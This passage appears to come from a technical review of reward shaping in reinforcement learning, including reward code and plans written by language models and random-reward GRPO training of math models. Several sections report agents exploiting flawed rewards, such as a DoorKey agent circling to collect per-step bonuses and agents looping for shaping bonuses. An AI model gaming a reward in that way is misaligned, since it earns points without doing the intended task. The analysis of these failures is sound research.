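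In the second case, the plan relied on that door but the maze did not have it. The agent could still walk to room B the long way and rejoin the plan there, but it had no guidance until it got there. DynaQ did better with this faulty plan than without shaping.

Shaping does not penalise the agent for looking for a flag that is missing from the planner's knowledge. But an abstract state lists all the flags the agent holds, so once the agent picks up the missing flag, neither its current state nor any later one matches the plan. The agent then has to find the remaining flags without help from the plan.

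To test a poorly ordered plan, the researchers merged the two halls and changed the plan so that it collected all six flags but took a longer route than necessary. A planner can produce such a plan even from complete and correct information, because most STRIPS planners of the time did not consider how far the agent has to walk for each action.

### Letting the agent correct the plan

A plan may also include flags that don't exist. An imaginary flag can do more damage than an imaginary door, because once it appears in the plan, every later state includes it. The agent can then never rejoin the plan, even if the rest is correct.

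Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, developed an agent that finds and removes such flags:

1. After each episode, the agent updates a confidence score for every flag in the plan. The score is the number of times it has found the flag divided by the number of times it has failed to.
2. If the score is below 0.3, the agent searches the flag's room the next time it enters. It tries every action in every cell it can reach there, without updating its policy.
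3. If it finds the flag, it resets the score. Otherwise it deletes the flag from the planner's information, and the planner makes a new plan.

The search protects real flags that the agent has failed to reach. The agent also waits a few hundred episodes before it starts checking, so it doesn't search for every flag it misses early on.

The researchers tested plans with one, two or three imaginary flags, running each test ten times for 50,000 episodes. An agent that kept the faulty plan performed below its potential throughout. After a few hundred episodes, the agent that revised its plan caught up with one that had a correct plan. Results were similar with up to eight imaginary flags.

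This method corrects only one type of error, and it needs a simulation in which the agent can jump back to an earlier cell during the search. It also assumes that an action taken in the same state always has the same result. If a flag were sometimes missing by chance, the agent might keep switching between treating it as present and treating it as missing.

Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2015), in *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, avoid the search by returning to guidance along many routes. Their planner stores a probability P for each move between abstract states. After every episode, it updates the probabilities as follows:

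P ← P + α(1 − P) if the agent made the move

P ← P + α(0 − P) if it did not

The method also adds any new moves the agent discovered, then solves the simplified game again to get new potentials. With α = 0.1, the probability of an imaginary door falls from 1 to 0.35 in ten episodes. The probability of a real door falls just as quickly if the agent doesn't use it, so the method can also undervalue a good route that the agent has neglected.

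In the flag maze, imaginary flags did not harm the agent with many routes, even when it never revised its information. If one route was impossible, the potentials still guided it along others. Having many routes was therefore an advantage here, whereas with correct information a single route was better because it helped SARSA concentrate its practice. The agent still had to revise its information when flags were missing from it or doors were in the wrong place, but with those revisions it performed about as well as an agent given correct information.

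The researchers also tested a small simulated drone that had to find a villain in a building without being caught. In most of the four buildings, an agent with uncorrected errors needed about 1,000 episodes to find the best policy. In one, it took more than 4,000 episodes to start improving. Agents that revised their information recovered much sooner, but after 15,000 episodes all the agents performed equally well, including those without shaping. Here the errors slowed learning but did not affect the final result, as the invariance theorem predicts.

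### Agents with conflicting plans

A plan can be correct for one agent and still fail because another agent is following its own plan. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) put two agents in the flag maze. Each knew only its own position and the flags it had picked up. Once both had reached the exit, each received 100 points for every flag they had collected between them.

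Under a joint plan, the first agent collects two flags and the second collects four. Under individual plans, each agent's plan is to collect all six. If both follow these individual plans, they clash at the second flag, and the agent that arrives too late can't complete any later step.

Over 30 runs, agents with either type of plan did significantly better than agents without shaping. Those with a joint plan consistently learned to collect all six flags and finished fastest. With individual plans, the first agent usually gave up its plan and went straight to the exit, while the second collected everything. The two still earned 600 points but took longer, and at a discount factor of 0.99, every ten extra steps reduce the value of that reward by almost a tenth.

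The invariance theorem guarantees less for several agents than for one. Potential-based shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. But a game can have several equilibria, some better than others, and shaping can affect which one the agents learn.

Devlin and Kudenko tried several remedies:

- **A competitive reward** made the first agent take part, but the pair no longer collected all the flags. Both agents went to the exit after two or three flags because they couldn't rely on the next one being there.
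- **High starting values** of 600 for every action made the agents explore more, and they sometimes learned to share the work. They still did worse than agents with a joint plan. With 12 flags, learning took so long that the researchers completed only one run.
- **Fewer conflicts** helped the agents learn faster. When each planned to collect only four flags, just two appeared in both plans. But someone has to know about both plans to arrange this.

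Adding a third agent did not make the conflicts worse. In a maze with 12 flags, the third agent started in the middle, and each agent was clearly closest to some of the flags. The three learned to divide the flags among themselves, although each still had a plan to collect all of them.

### Plans from language models

Designers can now get a plan from a language model instead of writing STRIPS rules. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to break a long task into subtasks, then rewards the agent frequently for progress. The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewards from such models often match or beat rewards designed by people. However, the models can produce false information or leave out important details, and a robot may be unable to carry out their plans.

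Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, compared plans from a small 2024 model, Qwen-2.5 14B, with correct plans written by people. On 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid games, the model's plans included 54.8% of the correct steps on average. The model's plans had eight steps, while the correct plans had about 3.6, and an average of 5.3 of the eight matched no correct step.

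These figures depend partly on wording. A step counted as a match if it contained at least half of the important words in the correct step, so an accurate but more detailed instruction could count as superfluous. The figures are also weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

A mismatch in wording caused a more serious problem in training. The program that checked whether the agent had completed a step looked for phrases such as "unlock the door", but the model wrote instructions such as "Turn left to face east again". In three training runs, the program never registered a completed step, so the agent saw the same outdated instruction throughout each game. It solved 9.3% of the games, compared with 28.1% for an agent without a planner. The difference could be due to chance, and both agents had only 30,000 training steps for a game that usually takes about 500,000. The researchers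 also switched off shaping to save computing time, so the test can't show whether the model's potentials would have helped.

Their method would have the model score how close the agent is to completing its current step g, then use that score as the potential:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Hounwanou and colleagues' argument that wrong scores can't change the best policy holds only while the agent stays on the same step. Suppose that finishing a step raises its score to 1, and that the next step starts with a score of 0. The agent is rewarded for reaching 1, but the next subtraction starts from 0, so it keeps the difference. This acts as a bonus for completing each step, and a large enough bonus can change the best policy. The researchers missed the problem in their numerical check because the three-state game they used had no sequence of steps. The terms would cancel if the formula used the new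 step when scoring the new state.

### Potentials from unreliable labels

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can provide a potential without writing a plan. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave the model pairs of images from a robot task and asked which image in each pair was closer to the goal. They used the answers to train a network that gives each image a potential between 0 and 0.9, while reaching the goal is worth 1.

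They used small models with 8 or 16 billion parameters, and the answers were often wrong. Always choosing the first image would be right 49.5% of the time. The table shows the models' accuracy and what happened when the researchers used this kind of answer as a potential or directly as an extra reward:

| Task | Correct answers | Used as a potential | Used directly as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
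| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster learning | Faster learning |
| Stove burner | 70.2% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Button | 59.4% | Faster learning | Interfered with learning |
| Window | 54.7% | Faster learning | Faster learning |
| Door | 48.5% | Slight improvement | Worse than no extra reward |
| Drawer | 47.7% | Slight improvement | Worse than no extra reward |

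Accuracy alone does not predict when a direct reward will do harm. The reward interfered with the burner task, where the model was 70.2% accurate, but helped with the window task, where it was 54.7% accurate. What the model rewards by mistake may matter more than how often it makes mistakes. In the button, window, door and drawer tasks, the model also chose the second image in a pair at least 80% of the time, but the researchers paired the images at random, so this bias gave no particular image a lasting advantage.

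Müller and Kudenko varied accuracy directly by replacing the model with a program that had the right answers and reversed a chosen share of them. In the door task, learning became clearly faster once at least 60% of the answers were right. When most were wrong, the agent tended to do worse at first than an agent without shaping, because the potential pushed it away from the goal. Over all of training, however, even agents given only wrong answers did better than those without shaping. The researchers suggest that the misleading rewards still made the agent explore more.

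### Reward code that a language model writes

Language models can also write the reward function as code. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) found that this approach performed about as well as rewards learned from a smaller open model's judgements, but only when it used a leading closed model and either expert demonstrations or specialist knowledge.

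Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested code from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The code was free to add any bonus, so the invariance theorem did not apply. In some games, the model's first attempt was worse than no shaping:

| Game | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
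| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

One common error was to reward the agent too often. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, one function gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved only about 5% of the games. In other cases, the model's functions used the game's interface incorrectly, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. Occasionally the bonuses were too small to have much effect.

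The quality of the reward function's code affected the success rate far more than random variation in training did. In DoorKey 8×8, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 points across different reward functions, but only 0.3 points across ten agents trained with the same function.

To repair the code, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes, then gave the model the agent's results and a warning about any likely fault. For example, an agent with high reward but a success rate below 20% was probably collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The model could revise its code up to three times.

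The revisions helped greatly in DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor, but much of the benefit came from telling the model which mistakes to avoid. When the model received only the agent's results, the success rate in KeyCorridor was 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised it to 70.7%, and specific warnings raised it to 86.7%, though this last increase was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues then gave three models the list and a full description of the interface before their first attempt, so revision had less to fix. In KeyCorridor, revision raised success from 84.2% to 99.9% with Claude Opus 5 and from 62.7% to 77.9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% with Haiku. None of the six changes across the three models and two games was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

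Warnings can also be wrong. In a small test with three runs per setting, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed the warning for high reward with low success. An agent making real progress can trigger this warning before it learns to finish the task, and the model may then remove a bonus that was working.

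## Can training keep the speed-up and remove the bias?

A designer can improve the advice by correcting a plan or rewriting a reward function. The designer can also accept imperfect advice and limit how much it affects the finished policy. Ways to do this include fading the advice out, giving it to a separate helper agent, learning how much weight it deserves, or requiring the agent to maintain its score on the task. All of these methods use the task's own reward to measure the true objective, so they work less well when the agent rarely earns that reward or when the reward poorly measures what the designer wants.

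### Fading the advice out

The fading method of Behboudian and colleagues, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged and keeps two value tables. Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from the task, and A(s, a) estimates the future reward from the advisor. Except when it explores at random, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The designer chooses a constant C, and the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent is an ordinary SARSA learner, with the same guarantee of eventually finding the best policy.

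Suppose the task favours the right action by 0.2, while a bad advisor favours a wrong one by 1. The agent follows the bad advice while ξ is above 0.2, which lasts 4 episodes if C is 5 and 40 if C is 50.

PIES found the best policy in the 2×2 grid even when the advisor rewarded every move away from the goal. With a good advisor, it learned faster than an agent without advice, though the gain was small because the task was easy. The gain was clearer in a 20×20 grid and in cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice only in the 2×2 grid.

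They also chose C to suit the advice, using 5 for the bad advisor and 50 for the good one in the small grid. A designer who knew that the advice was bad could leave it out, so this test shows that a suitable schedule exists but not how to find it in advance. The schedule also doesn't adapt to the agent's progress. If the agent hasn't found the task's reward by the time the advice runs out, it has to keep searching without advice.

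In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested Burda and colleagues' bonus for unfamiliar situations on 61 Atari games. Shrinking the bonus during training worked better than keeping it constant. However, some games needed more exploration late in training. In Carnival, the score of an agent with an adjustable bonus jumped near the end, just as the bonus's weight increased. A fixed fading schedule would have shrunk the bonus by then.

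### Learning from a helper's experience

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, kept the shaped reward away from the agent they cared about. A helper agent learns from the shaped reward, while the main agent learns only from the task's sparse reward. At first the helper chooses 95% of the actions, and its share then falls until the main agent plays alone. Both learn from the same games. For each action, the main agent's update is roughly

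ρ ∇ log π(a|s) · advantage

The advantage depends only on the task's reward. The factor ρ works as in the planner experiment, but here it compares the main agent's policy with the policy that chose the action. If the helper takes an action with probability 0.9 and the main agent would have taken it with probability 0.01, ρ is about 0.01, so even a success changes the main policy very little.

The researchers tested this in μRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. The agent had to attack the enemy, build as many combat units as possible, or defeat an opponent that played mostly at random. In the slow handover, the helper kept its 95% share for 2 million steps and lost it over the next 7 million. The fast handover took 0.8 million and 1 million steps. These are average scores on the task's reward over ten runs:

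| Training | Attack | Build units | Defeat the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Helper, slow handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Helper, fast handover | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Helper keeps half the actions | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |

In the third task, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the agent with the shaped reward gained little from winning. In a typical game, it built workers and soldiers but still hadn't won after 6,000 time steps, while an agent trained with a helper was about to win after 440.

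The speed of the handover mattered as much as the speed of fading does in PIES. The main agent failed to learn the hardest task when the handover was fast, and picked up the helper's habits when it was slow. The shaped reward for building units also rewarded gathering resources, so agents trained on it gathered everything before they built an army. After a slow handover, the main agent did the same, although it never received that reward, because it had seen too few games played any other way.

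A long run of games without reward could also make the main agent settle on a useless policy. Huang and Ontañón tried skipping updates from any batch of experience that contained no reward. This raised the score for building units from 2.95 to 9.48 with the fast handover, but lowered it from 8.31 to 6.96 with the slow one. In the battle task, it raised the score with the slow handover from 0.11 to 0.52.

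They did not test a misleading helper. Such a helper couldn't change the main agent's goal, but it could leave the agent's early experience without any wins. Any fault in the task's reward also affects the main agent. In the attack task, the agent earns a point for every valid attack, so it is rewarded for attacking even when a player trying to win would retreat.

### Learning how much to trust the advice

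Neither fading nor a helper tests whether the advice is any good. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, added such a test by multiplying the shaping reward f by a weight z that the program learns:

r′ = r + z(s, a) f(s, a)

An inner loop trains the policy on r′. An outer loop then adjusts z to make the resulting policy earn more of the task's reward r. In the simplest case, with one weight for all states and a single policy update, the outer loop's rule reduces to

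z ← z + κ (g_task · g_advice)

Here g_task is the change to the policy that would most increase the task's reward, g_advice is the change that the shaping reward would cause, and κ is a small step size. When the two changes point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and the weight rises. When they point in opposing directions, the weight falls and can become negative, which turns a penalty for good moves into a reward.

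In cart-pole, the agent lost 1 point when the pole fell, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. Good advice rewarded pushes that straightened the pole. With discrete actions, an agent without advice kept the pole up for about 170 steps, and agents with good advice came close to 200. The researchers then reversed the advice, so that it penalised pushes that straightened the pole. Agents that added this penalty directly to their reward did poorly throughout. Two of the three versions of the new method learned negative weights for the advice and did better than the agent without advice.

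Separate weights for different states worked best when the advice was good if the pole leaned one way and bad if it leaned the other. When the advice was all good or all bad, the agent learned faster with a single weight.

Hu and colleagues also tried shaping rewards drawn at random between −1 and 1. With discrete actions, all three versions reached about 150 steps, which was better than simply adding the random rewards but worse than the 170 steps of an agent without them. The learned weights therefore reduced the harm from the random rewards but did not make them useful.

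Cart-pole is a favourable test because an untrained agent drops the pole in almost every episode, so the outer loop has evidence from the start. In a game where the agent has never succeeded, g_task is zero and the weight stays at its initial value. The agent then treats the advice as an ordinary bonus, even if the advice is bad.

Hu and colleagues' simplest gradient rule looks only one policy update ahead, so it can miss effects that take longer to appear. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, instead asked how a change in the reward would alter the policy at the end of training. Their method, BARFI, learns a reward of the form

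r′ = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r + φ₃(s) f

It assumes that the inner loop trains until the policy stops changing, which means that the average update Δ(θ, φ) is zero. If the outer loop changes φ slightly, the policy's parameters θ must shift so that the update is zero again:

H dθ + B dφ = 0, so dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹B

H describes how the update changes with the policy, and B describes how it changes with the learned reward. Multiplying dθ/dφ by the gradient of the task's score gives the effect of each part of the learned reward on that score. The outer loop also penalises a high discount factor, which favours rewards that give the agent quick feedback on its actions.

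Gupta and colleagues compared the learned reward with two simpler uses of the same advice. In cart-pole, the advisor rewarded actions that matched either a good policy or a very poor one, and the maximum score was 500. In Mountain Car, it rewarded either a known good strategy or high speed, which is only partly helpful:

| Use of the advice | Cart-pole, good | Cart-pole, bad | Mountain Car, good | Mountain Car, partly helpful |
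|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the task's reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned combination | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The learned combination lost about 12 points of cart-pole score when the advice was good and gained more than 460 when it was bad. The results for potentials are weak evidence about potential-based shaping in general, because the researchers used the reward for each action directly as its potential, without the correction that such potentials need. An agent that followed good advice at every step therefore lost a little reward each time.

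Another test used a grid where the agent could get trapped in the same kind of loop as in the corridor. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, and every visit to the centre earned 50. BARFI learned to penalise visits to the centre, and the agent stopped circling there.

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward shaping as the same two-level problem. Its algorithm avoids the second derivatives in H, which BARFI has to approximate. In a 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma notes that tuning a reward on the true return does not prove that the best policy stays the same. The review lists both Hu and colleagues' method and BARFI among the methods that lack this proof. How fast a shaping reward can change before it destabilises the learner is also an open question.

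An outer loop that maximises a faulty measure can go wrong in the same way as an agent trained on a faulty reward. In Sokoban, an outer loop that maximised the game's own reward could favour advice that earns points for placing single boxes but leaves the puzzle unsolved. Scoring the outer loop on solved puzzles would avoid this problem but give it far fewer successes to learn from.

### Requiring a minimum score on the task

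Chen and colleagues let the agent collect bonuses on the condition that it does as well at the task as the best possible policy. Nobody knows that policy's score in advance, so they train a second agent on the task's reward alone and use its score as the standard. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains the main agent on

r′ = (1 + λ)r + f

and adjusts λ, which can't fall below zero, by the rule

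λ ← λ − η[J(π) − J(π₀)]

J(π) is the main agent's score on the task, J(π₀) is the second agent's score, and η is a step size. λ rises when the main agent is behind, giving the task more weight, and falls when it is ahead, giving the bonus more weight. The program estimates the gap between their scores from experience that the two agents share, which works only while their policies are similar.

On the 61 Atari games, an agent with a constant bonus for unfamiliar situations had a 49% chance of beating an agent without one, so on average the bonus made almost no difference. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating the agent without a bonus and a 59% chance of beating an agent with a fading bonus. In games where exploration is hard, EIPO did about as well as the best constant-bonus agent. Its gains were less consistent with a different exploration bonus, which may mean λ's starting value and the step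 size need tuning for each kind of bonus.

In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) argued that an unbiased method is of little use if its agents perform worse than agents trained on a good shaping reward. Their method, HEPO, uses the same rule for λ, but its second agent learns only from the shaping reward, so the main agent has to do at least as well at the task as an agent that follows the advice completely. Each agent collects half of the experience, and both learn from all of it.

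In tests on simulated robots, HEPO outperformed standard training when both used shaping rewards that experts had carefully tuned. Standard training often failed with shaping rewards written by non-experts, but HEPO could use them to reach the performance that agents achieved with expert-designed rewards.

The choice of second agent matters when the advice is bad. In the corridor with cells A, B and C, a bonus of 2 for entering B made looping worth 10.5 and walking to the goal worth 10.1. Suppose EIPO's second agent has learned to walk to the goal, for a task score of 8.1. If the main agent loops, its task score is zero, so λ rises. Once λ exceeds about 0.05, walking to the goal is again the better choice.

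Under HEPO, the second agent learns only from the bonus, so it loops forever and scores zero on the task. The main agent is required only to score at least as well, which any policy does. If the main agent reaches the goal, it leads by 8.1 points, so λ falls until looping becomes the better choice. Once the main agent starts to loop, both agents score zero and λ stops changing. HEPO therefore offers little protection against a bonus that leads to no success at all.

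EIPO has the same weakness if its second agent never finds the goal. If the task's reward is faulty, the constraint can make matters worse, because a higher λ pushes the agent harder towards the wrong result.

### What would change for an agent that follows random targets?

None of these papers tested a planner's targets, so a comparison has to rest on the update rules and the earlier Sokoban results.

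Gradually reducing the weight of the targets would suit tic-tac-toe, where random targets helped at first and the agent then stopped improving. The weight would not have to reach zero. In the earlier Sokoban example with one box, a detour to a random target was worthwhile when the solution was more than about 23 seconds away. Cutting the target's weight to a tenth raises that threshold to about 35 seconds, and cutting it to a hundredth raises it to about 46 seconds, which is past the end of a 45-second game. But one schedule is unlikely to suit all five levels of Sokoban, because the agent needs help for much longer on the hardest puzzles than on the easiest.

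A helper policy would chase the targets, while the main agent would learn only from the game's reward and so have no reason to follow a target that ruined the puzzle. Nachum and colleagues' Explore & Exploit agent had a similar design and did well on most of their tasks. In Go, however, a helper making random moves would almost never win, so it would give the main agent little to learn from. The main agent would also get no direct reward for moving accurately, which may be much of what agents learn from random targets.

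An outer loop could learn a reward weight that depends on the target, rather than scaling the reward for all targets together. It could then raise the reward for useful targets and lower it for harmful ones, gradually turning random advice into good advice. Bahrpeyma distinguishes a reward rule that changes during training, as this one would, from a fixed rule that depends on a changing state. Random targets currently follow a fixed rule, since the agent always earns the same amount for reaching the current target. Learning the weights would take many solved puzzles. If the outer loop measured the effect of only one update, it might also cut the reward for targets too early, because practice in steering improves the score only later. BARFI would account for the later benefit, but it needs the inner loop to converge, and the Sokoban agents trained for 15 billion steps.

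EIPO's constraint would compare the agent with a vanilla agent. On the hardest level with pegs, the agent with random targets did better than the vanilla agent, so λ would fall and the targets would keep their influence. On the easiest level it did worse, so λ would rise and reduce their influence. Each level would need its own λ, because with a single λ, gains on hard puzzles could hide losses on easy ones. HEPO would compare the agent with one rewarded only for reaching random targets. That agent would probably solve few puzzles, so HEPO's constraint might not correct the failures on the easiest level.

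## Do random rewards also help language models?

A random planner picks its targets by chance, but the agent earns the reward only by reaching them. If the target is the cell on the left, only going left earns the reward, so the agent can learn to move toward its targets. A random reward, by contrast, does not depend on what the agent does. If a coin toss decides the reward, going left and going right earn it equally often, so the agent cannot learn from it which way to go.

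On average, a random reward therefore gives a policy gradient no direction. Each update is proportional to the advantage A, which measures how much better the result was than expected. If A is independent of the action a and averages zero, then

E[A ∇ log π(a|s)] = E[A] · E[∇ log π(a|s)] = 0

Each update still moves the policy, but in a random direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that theory predicts drift in this case instead of learning.

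Random rewards did not help the simulated robots studied by Mahankali and colleagues or the cart-pole agents studied by Hu and colleagues. However, some language models have scored much higher on mathematics tests after training with rewards assigned at random.

### How language models learn from checked answers

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its policy gives a probability to every possible next token. During pretraining, the model learns these probabilities from a large amount of text. Developers can then train it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key.

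A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The advantage of an answer is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 answers get the same reward, the probabilities don't change.

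When a coin toss sets the reward, a typical group has eight answers with an advantage of 1 and eight with −1. If most of the model's answers are correct, most of the penalised answers would be correct as well as most of the rewarded ones, so the model's accuracy is no reason to expect random rewards to help it.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. If two training runs use the same random draws but different answer keys, they produce exactly the same model, because neither key affects any reward.

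### Large gains in one family of models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. They kept the training questions and the algorithm the same and changed only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These were the gains:

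| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 earlier answers by the model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching the model's most common answer, on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting a final answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

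Only the coin toss is a random reward. The format reward trains the model to present its answer as instructed. Rewarding incorrect answers may also teach the model something useful, because many of them are close to correct and the checker must still be able to read them.

The model improved by 15 to 20 points even when each answer had only a 0.1% chance of a random reward. At that rate, about 98% of the groups of 16 answers get no reward, so they cause no update. When the chance was zero, the model did not change.

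With the random reward, models from other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, stayed about the same or got worse. Size also seems to matter, as the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math improved later and by less on one of the tests. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), random rewards raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from a newer Qwen generation, by 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant.

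### A habit of writing code

Part of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, so it also wrote the output it predicted. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% of the time without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for about half of the observed gain. Shao and colleagues also tested the habit without training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the model's score by 15 points but cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

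Strengthening a model's habit helps only if that habit tends to lead to correct answers. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

Code is also only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without code, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for incorrect answers raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that training may also have strengthened other useful behaviors, such as not repeating text.

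### Does clipping favour existing habits?

A coin toss doesn't favour code, so something else must have made code more common. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in the update rule. GRPO makes several updates from one batch of answers, eight in their experiment. If R is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, training maximises

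min(R · A, clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where clip replaces any value of R outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. Once R is above 1.2, a positive advantage no longer raises the token's probability, but a negative advantage can still lower it. Below 0.8, only a positive advantage has an effect.

The limits affect common and rare tokens differently. In this example, a fair coin decides whether the answer gets a reward:

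| Old probability | Current probability | Effect if rewarded | Effect if not rewarded | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.025 | None | Down | Down |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | Up | Down | None |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | Up | None | Up |

If the rare token's probability rises by chance, it soon passes its upper limit of 0.024, and the next updates tend to push it back. The common token's upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can stop its probability from falling but not from rising. Over many updates, the model should use its most likely tokens more and more.

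Shao and colleagues tested this by training without clipping. The average probability of the model's tokens stayed about the same instead of rising, and its scores did not reliably improve. But two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also trained the model with only an eighth as many updates. The third removed clipping from the code. Its results varied widely between runs, and some runs did very well.

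Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping does not cause the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation compares the sizes of the pushes but not their directions. Random pushes partly cancel out, so a smaller steady push can eventually catch up with them. If each random push is 17 times as large as the steady one, this takes about 17², or 289, updates. Shao and colleagues' training had about 2,400 updates, so a small bias from clipping could still matter.

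The successful runs without clipping are stronger evidence against this explanation, but some of them may have been lucky. Suppose the share of answers with code starts at 65% and drifts like a fair random walk until it reaches 0% or 100%. It would end at 100% in 65% of runs and at 0% in the rest. Most runs would improve, even though the average share across runs stayed the same. Distinguishing a real effect from luck therefore takes many runs, and Chen and colleagues' comparison between models averaged only six runs per model.

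In the experiments, clipping consistently made the model's answers less varied, and they became more varied without it. Scores could rise in both cases, so less variety alone can't explain the gains.

### Had the model already seen the test?

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH-500 problems during pretraining, and random rewards made it recall the answers more often. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested its memory by showing it only the first 60% of each problem:

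| Model | Test | Completed the problem word for word | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The version of LiveMathBench in this test was new, so the models were unlikely to have seen it. The Qwen model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems but none of the LiveMathBench ones, which is strong evidence that it had memorised many MATH-500 problems.

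Shao and colleagues' own results also partly fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data cutoff, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The model's starting score of 49.4% is surprisingly low if it had memorized so many problems. Wu and colleagues found that this score depended heavily on the chat template, the standard markers placed around a user's question. The model had not learned to use the template in pretraining and scored much higher without it. Much of the apparent gain from training may therefore come from learning the format.

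Changing the prompt can have almost as much effect as training on random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

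To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the Qwen model's results. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

These problems also differ from MATH-500 in that they are pure calculations, often with long decimal answers, and the correct reward gave partial credit for answers that were close. A habit that helps with competition problems may help little with these calculations, so the lack of a gain here does not prove that the earlier gain came from memory.

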